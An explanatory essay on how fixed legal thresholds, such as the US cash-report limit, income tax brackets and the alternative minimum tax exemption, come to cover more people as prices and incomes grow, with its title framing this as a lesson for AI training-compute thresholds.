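# Fixed legal thresholds that came to cover ordinary people, and what they imply for AI compute thresholds

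## How a fixed threshold comes to cover more people

A fixed threshold is a number in a law or regulation that triggers a tax, a duty or an exemption, and that stays the same unless someone acts to change it. Governments have set such thresholds on incomes, cash payments, company mergers, the speed of exported computers and, in recent years, the amount of computation used to train an AI model. When the measured quantity grows but the threshold stays the same, the rule covers a larger share of people, firms or models. This growth in coverage is called threshold drift.

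Two American rules show what happens to a threshold with and without adjustment. Banks must report to the Treasury when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The Treasury chose that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department may raise the threshold, PYMNTS reported in *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The other rule requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities before they complete a large merger. In 2000, Congress set the minimum deal size that can require notice at $50 million and ordered that it be adjusted each year for growth in national output. The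 figure for 2026 is $133.9 million, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026).

### Proxies, target groups and ways to move a line

A legal threshold usually measures a proxy, a quantity that officials can observe and that stands in for something they cannot. The amount of cash stands in for crime, the size of a deal for harm to competition, and training compute for what an AI model can do. The target group is the people, firms or models that lawmakers said they meant to cover when they set the threshold. If they didn't say, researchers can still measure drift, but people can disagree about whether the rule now covers too many.

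Most of the thresholds in tax and finance are sums of money, and for these the first thing to work out is real value: what a sum is worth after allowing for changes in prices. If lawmakers set a threshold T when a price index stands at P₀, its real value once the index has reached P₁ is

T × P₀ / P₁.

GAO's figure of $72,880 implies that US prices rose about 7.3-fold between 1972 and 2023. A $10,000 threshold in 2023 was therefore worth what $1,372 had been worth in 1972. Inflation had cut the threshold's real value by 86 percent without a new rule.

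A government can undo or prevent such a cut in several ways. Indexing adjusts the threshold automatically by a published measure, such as consumer prices or national output. A reset is a one-off change by a legislature or agency. A patch is a temporary increase that lawmakers must renew, usually every year.

Resets are often combined with indexing, and the size of the initial increase then matters a good deal. An October 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate would raise the $10,000 cash line to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years after that. Since $30,000 is only about two-fifths of GAO's inflation-adjusted figure, the bill would prevent further erosion by inflation but make most of the past erosion permanent. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, went further with its own thresholds in 2025. Its final rule, *Adjusting and Indexing Certain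 Regulatory Thresholds*, generally raised them to make up for all the inflation since the agency had first set or last adjusted them, and then began indexing them.

### Drift and deliberate widening

Coverage can grow in three ways. Prices can rise, so that the same work or the same deal is recorded as a larger sum. Real incomes or real activity can rise, so that people earn more and firms do more business even at constant prices. Lawmakers can also widen the rule, which somebody has to propose and defend. Rising prices and real growth produce drift, which expands coverage without any such decision.

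Rising prices and rising real incomes usually combine to make a fixed threshold cover more people. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?* points out that $10,000 was more than the typical American household earned in a year in the early 1970s. More than four decades later, a typical family had earned that much by the middle of March. Part of this change came from inflation and part from families becoming richer, so adjusting the threshold for prices alone would have offset only the inflation.

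Lawmakers and regulators also deliberately widened the cash report's coverage. GAO found that new statutes and regulations brought in more types of institutions, and in 1987 the Treasury began requiring banks to add together a customer's separate cash transactions in a day. This extended the rule to people whose individual transactions were all below $10,000, without changing the threshold.

In November 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and the Federal Reserve abandoned a more open attempt to widen coverage. They withdrew a proposal to cut a different threshold, for keeping records of some cross-border transfers, from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported that the proposal was by then six years old and controversial. A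 twelvefold rise in prices would have cut the $3,000 threshold by the same proportion in real terms, without a proposal that anyone could oppose.

So a rising count of covered cases does not prove drift, even when the threshold is fixed. Besides the changes in scope, GAO mentions software that totals a customer's transactions more reliably than tellers do, which increases the number of cash reports, and a shift from cash to cards during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have reduced it. Isolating drift requires estimating how many of today's cases would still be above the threshold if it had moved with prices or incomes.

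### How fast coverage grows

How many more people a fixed threshold comes to cover depends both on how much real value it has lost and on how many cases lie just below it. Suppose a rule applies to incomes above $100,000 and all incomes rise by 10 percent. The rule now also covers everyone who earned between about $90,900 and $100,000, which could be very few people or a large number.

High incomes, large firms and large payments tend to thin out in a regular way that economists describe with a Pareto distribution. In its upper tail, the share of cases above a threshold T is proportional to T^−α, where the exponent α measures how quickly cases become rare as T rises. With α = 2, doubling the threshold leaves a quarter of the cases above it. If the whole distribution scales up by a factor g while the threshold scales up by a factor h, then

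new share / old share = (g / h)^α.

If α = 2 and incomes grow by 4 percent a year for 30 years, of which 2 points are inflation, incomes end up 1.04³⁰ = 3.24 times as high. With a fixed line, h is 1, and the share of people above the line is multiplied by 3.24² = 10.5. A rule that at first covered the top 1 percent would then cover the top 10.5 percent.

Indexing the line to the 2 percent inflation raises it by a factor of 1.81 over the same period and keeps its real value constant. Coverage still grows by a factor of (3.24 / 1.81)² = 3.2, because people have become richer. The share covered stays the same only if the line rises by 4 percent a year, as incomes do. If the line rises faster than incomes, it gradually stops covering the target group.

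| Yearly rise in the threshold | Threshold after 30 years, starting at $100,000 | Share covered, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 10.5% |
| 2% (prices) | $181,000 | 3.2% |
| 4% (incomes) | $324,000 | 1.0% |
| 5% (faster than incomes) | $432,000 | 0.6% |

The exponent varies by quantity, and data on covered cases give a rough estimate. GAO calculated that doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have cut the number of cash reports in 2023 by 65 percent. If doubling leaves 35 percent of the cases, α is about 1.5. With that value, the full inflation-adjusted threshold would cut reports by about 95 percent, which is consistent with GAO's finding of at least 90 percent. In the 30-year example, coverage under a fixed threshold would grow by a factor of 5.8 with an exponent of 1.5, compared with 10.5 with an exponent of 2.

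Such estimates call for caution. Banks file reports only on transactions above the threshold, so estimates of the number just below it rely on the shape of the distribution above. Some customers also split their payments to stay under $10,000, which distorts the distribution near the threshold. The Pareto formula describes only the tail, so once a threshold has fallen into the middle of the income distribution, coverage grows more slowly than the formula predicts, since it cannot pass 100 percent.

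### Which index to use

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services that households buy. The FDIC uses CPI-W, the version for urban wage earners and clerical workers. A chained consumer price index accounts for people switching to goods whose prices have risen less, so it usually grows a little more slowly than an ordinary one. A wage index tracks average pay, so it captures inflation and most of the growth in workers' real incomes. National output in current dollars reflects prices, productivity and the size of the workforce, and over long periods it tends to grow faster than the other measures.

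Amounts tied to different indexes can diverge within a few years. Under the merger law, the deal sizes that determine a company's filing fee follow gross national product, while the fees themselves follow consumer prices, according to the Federal Trade Commission's notice. Both are adjusted for changes since the year that ended in September 2022. By 2026, the deal size for the top fee had risen 17 percent, from $5 billion to $5.869 billion, and the fee had risen 9 percent, from $2.25 million to $2.46 million.

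The choice between them depends on what the threshold was for. In its final rule, the FDIC said it wanted to avoid the "undesirable and unintended outcome" of a rule's scope changing solely because of inflation. FDIC staff accepted that other methods recommended by commenters might have advantages, but preferred CPI-W because it targets price levels and is consistent and predictable. That makes sense if a threshold marks an absolute size, such as the size at which a bank can afford a certain kind of audit, since a bank that size can afford it however many other banks have grown larger. It makes less sense if the rule was meant for only the largest few, because real growth pushes more firms over the threshold just as inflation does, so the index has to include both. The merger statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, does this by tying the notification thresholds to gross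 national product.

The best long record of a threshold indexed to the quantity it measures comes from Social Security, the US public pension program. Workers pay Social Security tax on earnings up to a yearly limit. The limit was $176,100 in 2025 and moves with the national average wage, according to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*. It began at $3,000 in 1937, and its real value fell until the late 1960s. Congress tied it to wages in 1975. The share of workers who earned more than the limit fell from 15 percent that year to about 6 percent in 1983, according to an earlier Social Security Administration brief, and was still roughly 6 percent in the agency's *Taxable Maximum Earners* (2024). Indexing does not explain all of the drop, because the limit returned to automatic adjustment only after 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social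 Security Taxable Earnings Base*, but the four decades of stability since then are harder to explain without it.

Even with wage indexing, the share of all earnings that falls under the limit has shrunk from 90 percent since the early 1980s. The Economic Policy Institute's *A record share of earnings was not subject to Social Security taxes* explains that pay at the top has grown faster than the average wage. The Pareto formula shows how this can happen while the number of people above the line stays the same. People above a threshold T exceed it by an average of T / (α − 1). With α = 2, the average excess equals T. If top pay grows faster and α falls to 1.8, the average excess becomes 1.25 T, so a quarter more earnings escape the tax with no change in the headcount. Indexing to average wages keeps coverage steady only as long as incomes near and above the line grow at the same rate as the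 average. Otherwise, it can hold the share of people above the line steady while the share of earnings above it changes.

### Burdens and lost protections

Whether drift hurts the people it reaches depends on what happens when they cross the threshold. Crossing a tax or reporting threshold adds a burden, while crossing an exemption threshold can remove a protection. For example, US securities rules let people above certain levels of income or wealth buy investments that come without the usual disclosures, on the theory that they can look after themselves. Because those levels are fixed, the rules gradually apply the same theory to households of ordinary means.

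The Social Security limit caps both the earnings that workers pay tax on and the earnings that count towards their pensions, as the Social Security Administration explains. So while the limit's real value was falling, higher earners paid tax on less of their pay and built up smaller pensions. The agency's earlier brief lists better financing for the system and meaningful benefits for middle and higher earners among Congress's aims in changing the limit over the years.

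## US income tax brackets in the 1970s and the decision to index them

An income tax schedule is a set of thresholds. American families pay nothing on income covered by exemptions and deductions, a low rate on the next slice, and higher rates on the slices above that. Until 1985, federal law set the boundaries of these slices, called brackets, as fixed dollar amounts. When prices and pay rose together, a family's income could buy no more than before, but more of it fell into the higher brackets. Economists call the resulting rise in tax rates bracket creep, or fiscal drag in the United Kingdom.

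A family's marginal rate is the percentage it pays on its last dollar, and its average rate is its tax as a share of all its income. The marginal rate is higher, because exemptions and low brackets shelter the first dollars. A raise that only matches inflation comes on top of existing income, so the family pays the marginal rate on all of it. For a small raise,

percentage rise in tax ≈ (marginal rate / average rate) × percentage rise in income.

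*The Case for Indexing* (Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, 1980) gives the example of a family of four with an income of $15,000 in 1979. Its marginal tax rate was 18 percent, about 2.2 times its average rate of 8.3 percent. If prices and the family's pay both rose by 10 percent, its tax would rise by 23 percent, from $1,242 to $1,530, which is $164 more than if the tax had only kept pace with prices.

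This family crossed into the 21 percent bracket, but most taxpayers could lose to inflation without changing brackets, because a larger share of their income would fall in the highest bracket they had already reached. Sanders and Greene (1980) pointed this out in *Indexing the Individual Income Tax for Inflation*, written for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Inflation raises taxes by the largest percentage for people who owe only a little, because their marginal rate is highest relative to their average rate. Sanders and Greene calculated that inflation of 13.3 percent would raise the tax of a couple with two children and an income of $10,000 by 57 percent, compared with 24 percent for the same family with $50,000. The richer family would still lose a larger share of its real after-tax income, 2.1 percent against 1.5 percent, because tax took a larger part of its income to begin with.

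### One family from 1967 to 1979

A couple with two children who earned $10,000 in 1967 would have needed about $21,770 in 1979 to have the same real income, since the yearly price increases that Sanders and Greene list multiply to 2.18. In 1967 the couple could subtract four exemptions of $600 each and a standard deduction of $1,000, which left $6,600 of taxable income. The Tax Foundation's *Historical Federal Individual Income Tax Rates, 1862-2025* shows that the 1967 rate for couples was 19 percent on taxable income from $4,000 to $8,000 and reached 28 percent at $16,000.

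| | 1967 | 1979, with 1967 law unchanged | 1979, actual law | 1979, with 1967 law indexed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $10,000 | $21,770 | $21,770 | $21,770 |
| Exemptions and standard deduction | $3,400 | $3,400 | $7,400 | $7,400 |
| Tax | $1,114 | $3,924 | $2,690 | $2,425 |
| Marginal rate | 19% | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| Average rate | 11.1% | 18.0% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

If the 1967 law had stayed unchanged, the family would have paid about $1,500 more in 1979 than under an indexed version of the same law. Congress's tax cuts removed roughly four-fifths of that increase. Congress had raised this family's exemptions and standard deduction almost exactly in line with prices, but had widened the brackets by much less. The brackets accounted for the rest of the increase and left the family with a marginal rate five points higher on the same real income.

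### What the tax cuts gave back

Congress cut income taxes in 1969, 1971, 1975, 1976, 1977 and 1978. To measure how much these cuts offset the tax increases caused by inflation, Sanders and Greene compared actual tax with a simulated tax indexed to consumer prices from 1967. Between 1967 and 1979, actual tax averaged 12.1 percent of personal income (excluding transfers such as Social Security benefits), while the indexed tax would have averaged 11.7 percent. In 1972 and 1973, people paid less than they would have under indexing. By 1979, they paid 1.1 percentage points more, or about $18 billion.

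In total, Congress's tax cuts came close to offsetting what inflation had added to the tax, but they did not return the money to the people who had lost it. Most of the cuts before 1978 raised exemptions and the standard deduction, which helped low earners most. At 1978 incomes, taxpayers with $5,000 to $10,000 paid about a quarter less on average than they would have under the 1967 law indexed for inflation. Those with $20,000 to $30,000 paid 16 percent more, and those with $50,000 to $100,000 paid 40 percent more. Congress could have chosen the same redistribution under indexing, but it would have had to vote for the increases as well as the cuts.

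Marginal rates rose much more than average rates. In 1967, 2.5 percent of taxable returns faced a marginal rate of 30 percent or more, and Sanders and Greene put the share at 20.6 percent in 1979. Steuerle and Hartzmark (1981), in *Individual Income Taxation 1947-79*, ranked all returns by marginal rate and found that the rate at the 95th percentile rose from 26 percent in 1961 to 38 percent in 1979. About 30 percent of returns faced lower rates in 1979 than in 1961 because Congress had cut the bottom rates. Barro and Sahasakul (1983), in *Measuring the Average Marginal Tax Rate from the Individual Income Tax*, estimated that the income-weighted average marginal rate rose from 24 percent in 1970 to 30 percent in 1980. These figures reflect real income growth and changes in the law as well as inflation, so they overstate the effect of inflation alone on the upper half of taxpayers.

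### The argument over indexing

Supporters of indexing mainly objected that tax rates were rising without a vote. Congress later gave the same reason for acting, saying it wanted to avoid "inequitable, unlegislated tax increases and induced spending," according to a report carried by Tax Notes. "Induced spending" refers to the argument that revenue growing faster than incomes let Congress spend more without raising tax rates or the deficit. The record of the 1970s gives this argument only modest support, because Congress returned most of the extra revenue within a few years.

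Opponents of indexing wanted to keep the discretion that inflation gave Congress. If the economy needed restraint, lawmakers could put off the next tax cut. Under indexing, they would have to cut spending or vote for higher rates, and the only recent rate increase had been a surcharge during the Vietnam War. Frequent tax cuts also made it easier to revise the tax code, because Congress could give some groups a smaller cut instead of openly raising their taxes.

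Some opponents also thought indexing would weaken resistance to inflation by leaving households more money to spend and protecting them from one of inflation's costs. Sanders and Greene reported simulations on two economic models, in which indexing added 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to the projected rise in consumer prices over three years. That is small compared with inflation at the time, although the models could not capture any effect on public attitudes.

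Canada provided the closest precedent. From 1974 it raised exemptions, brackets and some deductions each year by the rise in consumer prices, and by 1979 the total adjustment had reached 66 percent. Canada's federal budget went from a surplus of $1.1 billion in 1974 to a deficit of $11.4 billion in 1978, as American opponents of indexing would have predicted, though an economic slowdown and other tax cuts contributed. Real growth in federal spending also fell, from about 9 percent a year before 1974 to about 2 percent a year after 1975. American supporters would have expected this, and some Canadian observers gave indexing part of the credit. Finance officials told CBO that politicians got little thanks for tax savings that arrived automatically. In May 1980 the deputy finance minister raised the possibility of ending indexing to reduce the deficit.

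States began indexing their income taxes before the federal government did. Six did so in about two years, according to the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a federal advisory body that had recommended indexing since 1976. The commission also cited a 1978 poll in which 57 percent of respondents preferred indexing to periodic tax cuts.

*Federal Income Tax Reform in 1985* (Tatom, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 1985) reports that the Black Caucus in the House was the first group in Congress to call for indexing in the 1981 tax bill. This makes sense given how heavily bracket creep raised low earners' taxes. The Senate Finance Committee added indexing to its bill as a separate amendment in June. President Reagan then argued for it in a televised address before the decisive House vote (Tax Foundation, *Tax Indexing Turns 30*).

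### What the 1981 Act indexed

The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 cut tax rates in stages, by a cumulative 23 percent by 1984, and delayed indexing until 1985. From then on, the personal exemption, the brackets and the standard deduction (at the time a bracket with a zero rate) would rise with the consumer price index for all urban consumers. The first adjustment, of 4.1 percent, raised the exemption from $1,000 to $1,040 and the income a couple could receive tax-free, before counting exemptions, from $3,400 to $3,540.

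Each year's adjustment used prices up to the previous September, so that the tax authorities had time to print forms. Because of this lag, indexing could hold real tax burdens steady only over several years, with taxpayers gaining a little when inflation slowed and losing a little when it sped up.

The Act did not index most of the tax code's other fixed sums. Sanders and Greene had listed about 80 sections of the code that contained one. The sums left unindexed included the $2,400 limit on child care expenses that counted towards a credit, the $2,000 limit on deductible retirement contributions, and the amounts in the alternative minimum tax. There were practical reasons to index only a few sums. CBO estimated that indexing the brackets and the standard deduction would offset nearly 70 percent of the tax increase caused by inflation, and that adding the personal exemption and the earned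 income credit, a payment to low-paid workers, would offset almost all of it. Indexing everything else would have complicated tax forms and preserved many special tax breaks that some lawmakers hoped inflation would shrink.

Leaving the earned income credit unindexed was costly for the poorest taxpayers. Indexing it would have added only about $400 million to a revenue loss of more than $14 billion in fiscal 1981, but nearly all of the $400 million would have gone to people with incomes below $10,000. For the other unindexed provisions, the estimates measured only what each fixed sum was worth at the time, though a provision that affected few people in 1981 could affect many more once incomes had doubled.

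### The attempts to repeal it

Indexing came under attack before it took effect, mainly because forecasts showed large budget deficits for years ahead. The Congressional Budget Office's *Distributional Implications of Repeal or Delay of Income Tax Indexation* (1983) gave estimates of what Congress could raise by dropping it:

| Fiscal year | Repeal, billions of dollars | One-year delay, billions of dollars |
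|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 6 | 6 |
| 1986 | 17 | 10 |
| 1987 | 28 | 11 |
| 1988 | 40 | 12 |

The revenue gain from repealing indexing would have grown quickly, even with inflation of only 4 to 5 percent, because each missed adjustment added to the earlier ones. Delaying indexing by one year would also have raised money indefinitely, since the brackets would never have made up the lost year. If indexing had been repealed, a family of four with an income of $10,000 in 1983 would have paid $188 more tax in 1988, an increase of 47 percent. A family with an income of $50,000 would have paid $1,112 more, an increase of 12 percent.

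Advocates of delay also argued that the 1981 rate cuts had turned out more generous than Congress intended. In 1981, forecasters had expected inflation to erode the cuts by $108 billion over fiscal 1983 and 1984, but by early 1983 they expected only $49 billion. Delaying indexing would let inflation trim the cuts to the planned size. But a delay would have fallen hardest on the families that the cuts had helped least. Tatom calculated that a family with half the median income paid 5.4 percent of its income in tax in 1984, up from 4.3 percent in 1980 on the same real income, despite the rate cuts. Indexing survived, although a prominent reform plan by Senator Bill Bradley and Representative Richard Gephardt would have abolished it.

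### The change of index in 2017

The tax law of December 2017 kept indexing but, starting with the 2018 tax year, switched it to the chained consumer price index, which usually grows more slowly. If the chained index grows by a quarter of a percentage point less each year, the difference compounds, leaving brackets about 2.5 percent lower after ten years and 7 percent lower after thirty than under the old index. McClelland's *Adjusting the Individual Income Tax for Inflation* notes that the chained index did not grow more slowly during the recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic.

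Sanders and Greene had warned before 2017 that the ordinary index probably overstated the effect of energy prices, because its fixed basket didn't account for people using less energy. They estimated that indexing by a broader measure of prices would have reduced the revenue loss in fiscal 1981 from $14.6 billion to $10.2 billion. If the chained index is the better measure of living costs, taxpayers had been getting a small real tax cut every year under the old index until the switch ended it. The switch also widened the gap between the growth of brackets and the growth of incomes.

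### Real growth after indexing

Indexing to prices stops only the part of bracket creep that inflation causes. In the Advisory Commission's example, a family that gets a real raise of 5 percent on top of inflation pays about 10 percent more real tax even with indexed brackets, because its marginal rate is about twice its average rate. In Sanders and Greene's simulation, an indexed tax rose from 11.0 percent of personal income in 1967 to 12.3 percent in 1979. That probably overstates the effect, since they applied one ratio to all growth, including growth that came from more people working. In the 1970s, Denmark went further and tied its exemptions and brackets to hourly earnings.

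American tax rates fell after 1981. A median-income family of four paid 11.8 percent of its income in 1981, 8.9 percent in 1987 and 6.7 percent in 2001, according to Burman and Maag in *Income Tax Burden Peaked in 1980s*. Indexing cannot explain the fall, because at best it keeps the tax on a given real income constant. Burman, Gale and Weiner found in *Six Tax Laws Later* that three-quarters of taxpayers faced statutory rates above 15 percent in 1980 and less than a quarter did in 1995, mainly because of the rate cuts of 1981 and 1986. Inflation had eroded the tax cuts of the 1970s, and indexing kept it from doing the same to these later cuts.

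## The alternative minimum tax

In January 1969, Treasury Secretary Joseph Barr told Congress that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax. *The Individual AMT* (Burman, Gale et al., 2002) reports that members of Congress received more letters that year about those 155 people than about the Vietnam War. By the end of the year, Congress had passed a minimum tax aimed at people who used tax breaks to avoid most or all of their income tax. Its successor, the alternative minimum tax (AMT), is a second calculation of income tax that allows fewer deductions, and people pay whichever bill is higher. When Congress voted in 1981 to index the regular tax brackets for inflation, it left the dollar amounts in the AMT fixed.

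The figure of 155 refers to the non-payers who prompted the law, though it is sometimes given as the number of people the tax originally covered. About 20,000 taxpayers paid the minimum tax in 1970, its first year, and about as many paid it in 1975, according to data that Lim and Rohaly compiled in *The Individual Alternative Minimum Tax* (2009) for the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington. Measuring the tax's growth from 155 would exaggerate it about 130-fold.

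Sources disagree about which year the 155 paid nothing. The Joint Economic Committee's *The Alternative Minimum Tax for Individuals* (2001) refers to 1967 tax returns, while *The Expanding Reach of the Individual Alternative Minimum Tax* (Burman, Gale and Rohaly, 2003) gives the year as 1966. A table in the committee's study shows exactly 155 non-payers for 1967, but the committee's staff seem to have taken that number from Barr, so it is not independent evidence. The timing slightly favors 1966, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sent its complete 1967 statistics to the Treasury Secretary only in August 1969 (*Statistics of Income 1967*, 1969), although Barr may have had preliminary figures. The confusion may have begun because people reported their 1966 income on returns they filed in 1967.

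### From an add-on tax to a parallel tax

The 1969 tax was paid in addition to the regular income tax. Taxpayers added up their "preferences," meaning income that the regular tax left out or generous deductions that it allowed. The largest preference was the untaxed part of capital gains, which are profits from selling assets such as shares. Taxpayers then subtracted $30,000 and their regular income tax from the total, and paid 10 percent of what was left. Someone with $250,000 of preferences and a regular tax bill of $20,000 would have owed another $20,000.

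Congress deliberately widened the tax in 1976, after the Treasury found that 244 people with high incomes had still paid no income tax in 1974. The new law raised the rate to 15 percent, reduced the exemption and added some itemized deductions to the list of preferences. The number of payers rose from about 20,000 to 250,000 in one year. The change seems to have worked among people with the highest incomes. Only 22 returns with incomes of $200,000 or more showed no tax for 1976, according to the Treasury Department's *High Income Tax Returns* (1978).

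Two years later, Congress worried that the tax was discouraging investment, so it moved capital gains into a new parallel tax, the AMT, with its own rates and a $20,000 exemption. In 1982 it repealed the add-on tax and moved almost all the remaining preferences into the AMT. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Finance Committee said its objective that year was to ensure that no one with "substantial economic income" could avoid all tax. This is the clearest official statement of the target group, though in 1969 Congress had also complained about people with high incomes who paid lower rates than people with modest incomes.

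The tax reform of 1986 removed most of the AMT's original purpose. Excluded capital gains had made up 85 percent of AMT preferences, and the regular tax now covered capital gains in full. The number of taxpayers affected fell from 610,000 in 1986 to 140,000 in 1987. Most of what the AMT still added back was ordinary deductions. In 1993, Congress set the exemption at $45,000 for married couples and $33,750 for single people, and did not change it again until 2001.

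### Computing the tax

Under the rules for 2000, a taxpayer went through five steps:

1. Work out the regular income tax before credits.
2. Return to taxable income and add back the deductions that the AMT does not allow, including personal exemptions, the standard deduction, and state and local taxes.
3. Subtract the AMT exemption. Married couples lost 25 cents of their exemption for each dollar of AMT income above $150,000.
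4. Apply a rate of 26 percent to the first $175,000 of what remains and 28 percent to the rest.
5. Compare the two bills and pay the higher one.

Strictly speaking, the AMT is the amount by which the second bill exceeds the first. The Joint Economic Committee cites a GAO example of a couple with six children and $80,000 in wages. They rented their home and had no significant deductions of their own.

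| | Regular tax | AMT |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Standard deduction | −$7,350 | Not allowed |
| Eight personal exemptions | −$22,400 | Not allowed |
| AMT exemption | Does not apply | −$45,000 |
| Income subject to tax | $50,250 | $35,000 |
| Tax before credits | $8,377 | $9,100 |
| Child tax credit | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Final bill | $5,377 | $6,100 |

The AMT raised this family's tax by $723, or 13 percent, because the couple had many children. With two children, they would have had four fewer exemptions of $2,800 each. Their regular tax before credits would have been about $11,500, above the $9,100 due under the AMT, so the AMT would not have affected them.

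Indexing the exemption would also have spared the family from the AMT. The committee calculated that the couples' exemption would have needed to be about $54,000 in 2001 to keep up with inflation since 1993. With that exemption, the family's AMT calculation would have come to $6,760 before credits, less than its regular tax.

The AMT taxed less of the family's income than the regular tax did. It produced a higher bill because it charged 26 percent from the first dollar above the exemption, while most of the family's regular taxable income fell in the 15 percent bracket. Lim and Rohaly estimated that, if Congress let a temporary increase in the exemption lapse, 87 percent of AMT taxpayers in 2010 would likewise have less income subject to the AMT than to the regular tax.

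Some other add-backs mainly affect when people owe tax. An employee who uses an incentive stock option to buy shares below their market price, and keeps the shares past the end of the year, owes no regular tax until selling them. Under the AMT, the discount counts as income at once. When technology shares collapsed after 2000, some employees owed AMT on gains that had disappeared. They received a credit against future regular tax, but Burman and colleagues note that people with modest incomes might never be able to use it.

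### The number of payers and the forecasts for 2010

Lim and Rohaly also count people who paid no AMT but lost tax credits because of it, so their figure for 1997 is 900,000. The Joint Economic Committee reports 618,000 returns on which people paid the tax directly that year. The figures for 2005 and 2009 are estimates from the Tax Policy Center's tax model.

| Year | Taxpayers affected | Law in force |
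|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 20,000 | New add-on tax |
| 1976 | 250,000 | Higher rate and lower exemption |
| 1986 | 610,000 | Parallel tax with an exemption fixed in 1982 |
| 1987 | 140,000 | Regular tax covers capital gains in full |
| 1997 | 900,000 | Exemption fixed in 1993 |
| 2000 | 1.6 million | Exemption fixed in 1993 |
| 2005 | 4.0 million | Lower regular tax and temporarily higher exemption |
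| 2009 | 4.0 million | Lower regular tax and temporarily higher exemption |

New laws caused the two largest jumps in this record, in 1976 and 1987. The steady growth between 1987 and 2000 looks much more like drift, although Congress raised AMT rates in 1990 and 1993.

About 4.4 million taxpayers filed the AMT form in 1997, but the AMT changed the taxes of only about a fifth of them. The Joint Economic Committee roughly estimated that the time spent preparing the forms was worth $360 million, or 9 percent of what the tax raised, compared with 1.6 percent for the income tax generally.

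Forecasts of the number of payers in 2010 were much higher than the numbers recorded so far. In May 2001, just before a large cut in the regular income tax, the committee reported a projection of 17 million. After the cut, Burman and colleagues projected 35.6 million, a third of all taxpayers. In 2005, the Tax Foundation cited a Congressional Budget Office projection of about 30 million. An earlier edition of *The Individual Alternative Minimum Tax* (Leiserson and Rohaly 2008) projected more than 33 million. In October 2009, Lim and Rohaly lowered the figure to 27.4 million, probably in part because the recession had reduced incomes.

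None of this happened, because Congress raised the exemption for 2010. Lim and Rohaly expected the AMT to affect 4.4 million taxpayers that year if the exemption was higher and adjusted for inflation. The larger numbers were projections under existing law, which would have returned the couples' exemption to $45,000. We can learn little from them about how well forecasters could predict the number of payers, since Congress never let that law take effect.

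The projections also depended heavily on inflation. Burman and colleagues assumed 2.5 percent a year. They calculated that at 3.5 percent, about 42 million taxpayers would have paid the AMT in 2010, and revenue would have been $199 billion instead of $141 billion.

### Inflation, tax cuts and ordinary deductions

Because the AMT depends on a comparison of two bills, it can cover more people when the AMT bill rises or when the regular bill falls. Inflation raised the AMT bill by eroding the AMT exemption, while the regular tax's brackets and exemptions were indexed. At the same real income, a taxpayer's AMT bill therefore grew faster than the regular one. A modest loss in the exemption's real value could bring in many people whose two bills had been close. Between 1993 and 2000, inflation reduced that value by about a sixth, and the number of taxpayers affected more than tripled, from 470,000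 to 1.6 million. Real income growth and rising stock-market wealth probably also contributed to the increase.

The tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 reduced the regular tax permanently or for many years but gave only temporary relief from the AMT. For millions of people, the AMT would therefore exceed their regular tax and cancel part of the cut. Lim and Rohaly estimated that in 2010, without another increase in the AMT exemption, the AMT would cancel a quarter of the regular tax cut overall, and 63 percent of it for households with incomes between $200,000 and $500,000.

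Burman and colleagues estimated how many people the AMT would affect in 2010 under different versions of the law:

| Version of the law | Taxpayers affected in 2010 |
|---|---|
| AMT indexed since the regular tax was, no 2001 cut | About 300,000 |
| AMT not indexed, no 2001 cut | 17.9 million |
| AMT not indexed, with the 2001 cut | 35.6 million |
| AMT indexed only after 2002, with the 2001 cut | About 11 million |

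By these estimates, roughly half of the expected growth came from the lack of indexing and half from the tax cuts. But the two causes overlapped, because many people would owe the AMT only if both the exemption stayed fixed and their regular tax fell. Indexing after 2002 would therefore have kept about 25 million people off the AMT, which is more than half of the total. Lim and Rohaly's later projections don't support the Tax Foundation's claim that the tax cuts were "a far more important factor" than the lack of indexing, since 14.8 million of the 27.4 million people would have owed the AMT even without the cuts.

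Real income growth would have kept adding payers even with indexing. Lim and Rohaly expected the number of taxpayers affected to rise from 4.4 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2020 if Congress extended the tax cuts, raised the exemption and indexed it from 2009.

The deductions that the AMT disallowed mostly determined who had to pay it. In 2000, state and local taxes made up 54 percent of the difference between regular taxable income and AMT income, personal exemptions 23 percent, and miscellaneous expenses 20 percent. These deductions are common, and having children or living in a high-tax state is not usually a way to avoid tax. The AMT used deductions as a proxy for tax avoidance, and the proxy became less accurate as the exemption lost value and the tax reached people with lower incomes.

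Lim and Rohaly compared the share of tax filers affected in 2009, when Congress had temporarily raised the exemption, with the share in 2010 if it did not do so again:

| Group | 2009 | 2010 without an increase |
|---|---|---|
| No children | 2.1% | 13.3% |
| Three or more children | 8.0% | 41.6% |
| Low-tax states | 1.7% | 16.6% |
| High-tax states | 4.8% | 24.4% |
| Single | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Married, filing jointly | 5.5% | 40.4% |
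| Income of $75,000 to $100,000 | 0.5% | 37.2% |
| Income of $200,000 to $500,000 | 48.8% | 92.0% |
| Income of $1 million or more | 40.3% | 48.7% |

State taxes would have mattered less as the AMT covered more people. In 2009, filers in high-tax states were almost three times as likely to face the AMT as those in low-tax states. In 2010, they would have been only 47 percent more likely, because the exemption would have been so low that many people without large state tax bills would have owed the tax too.

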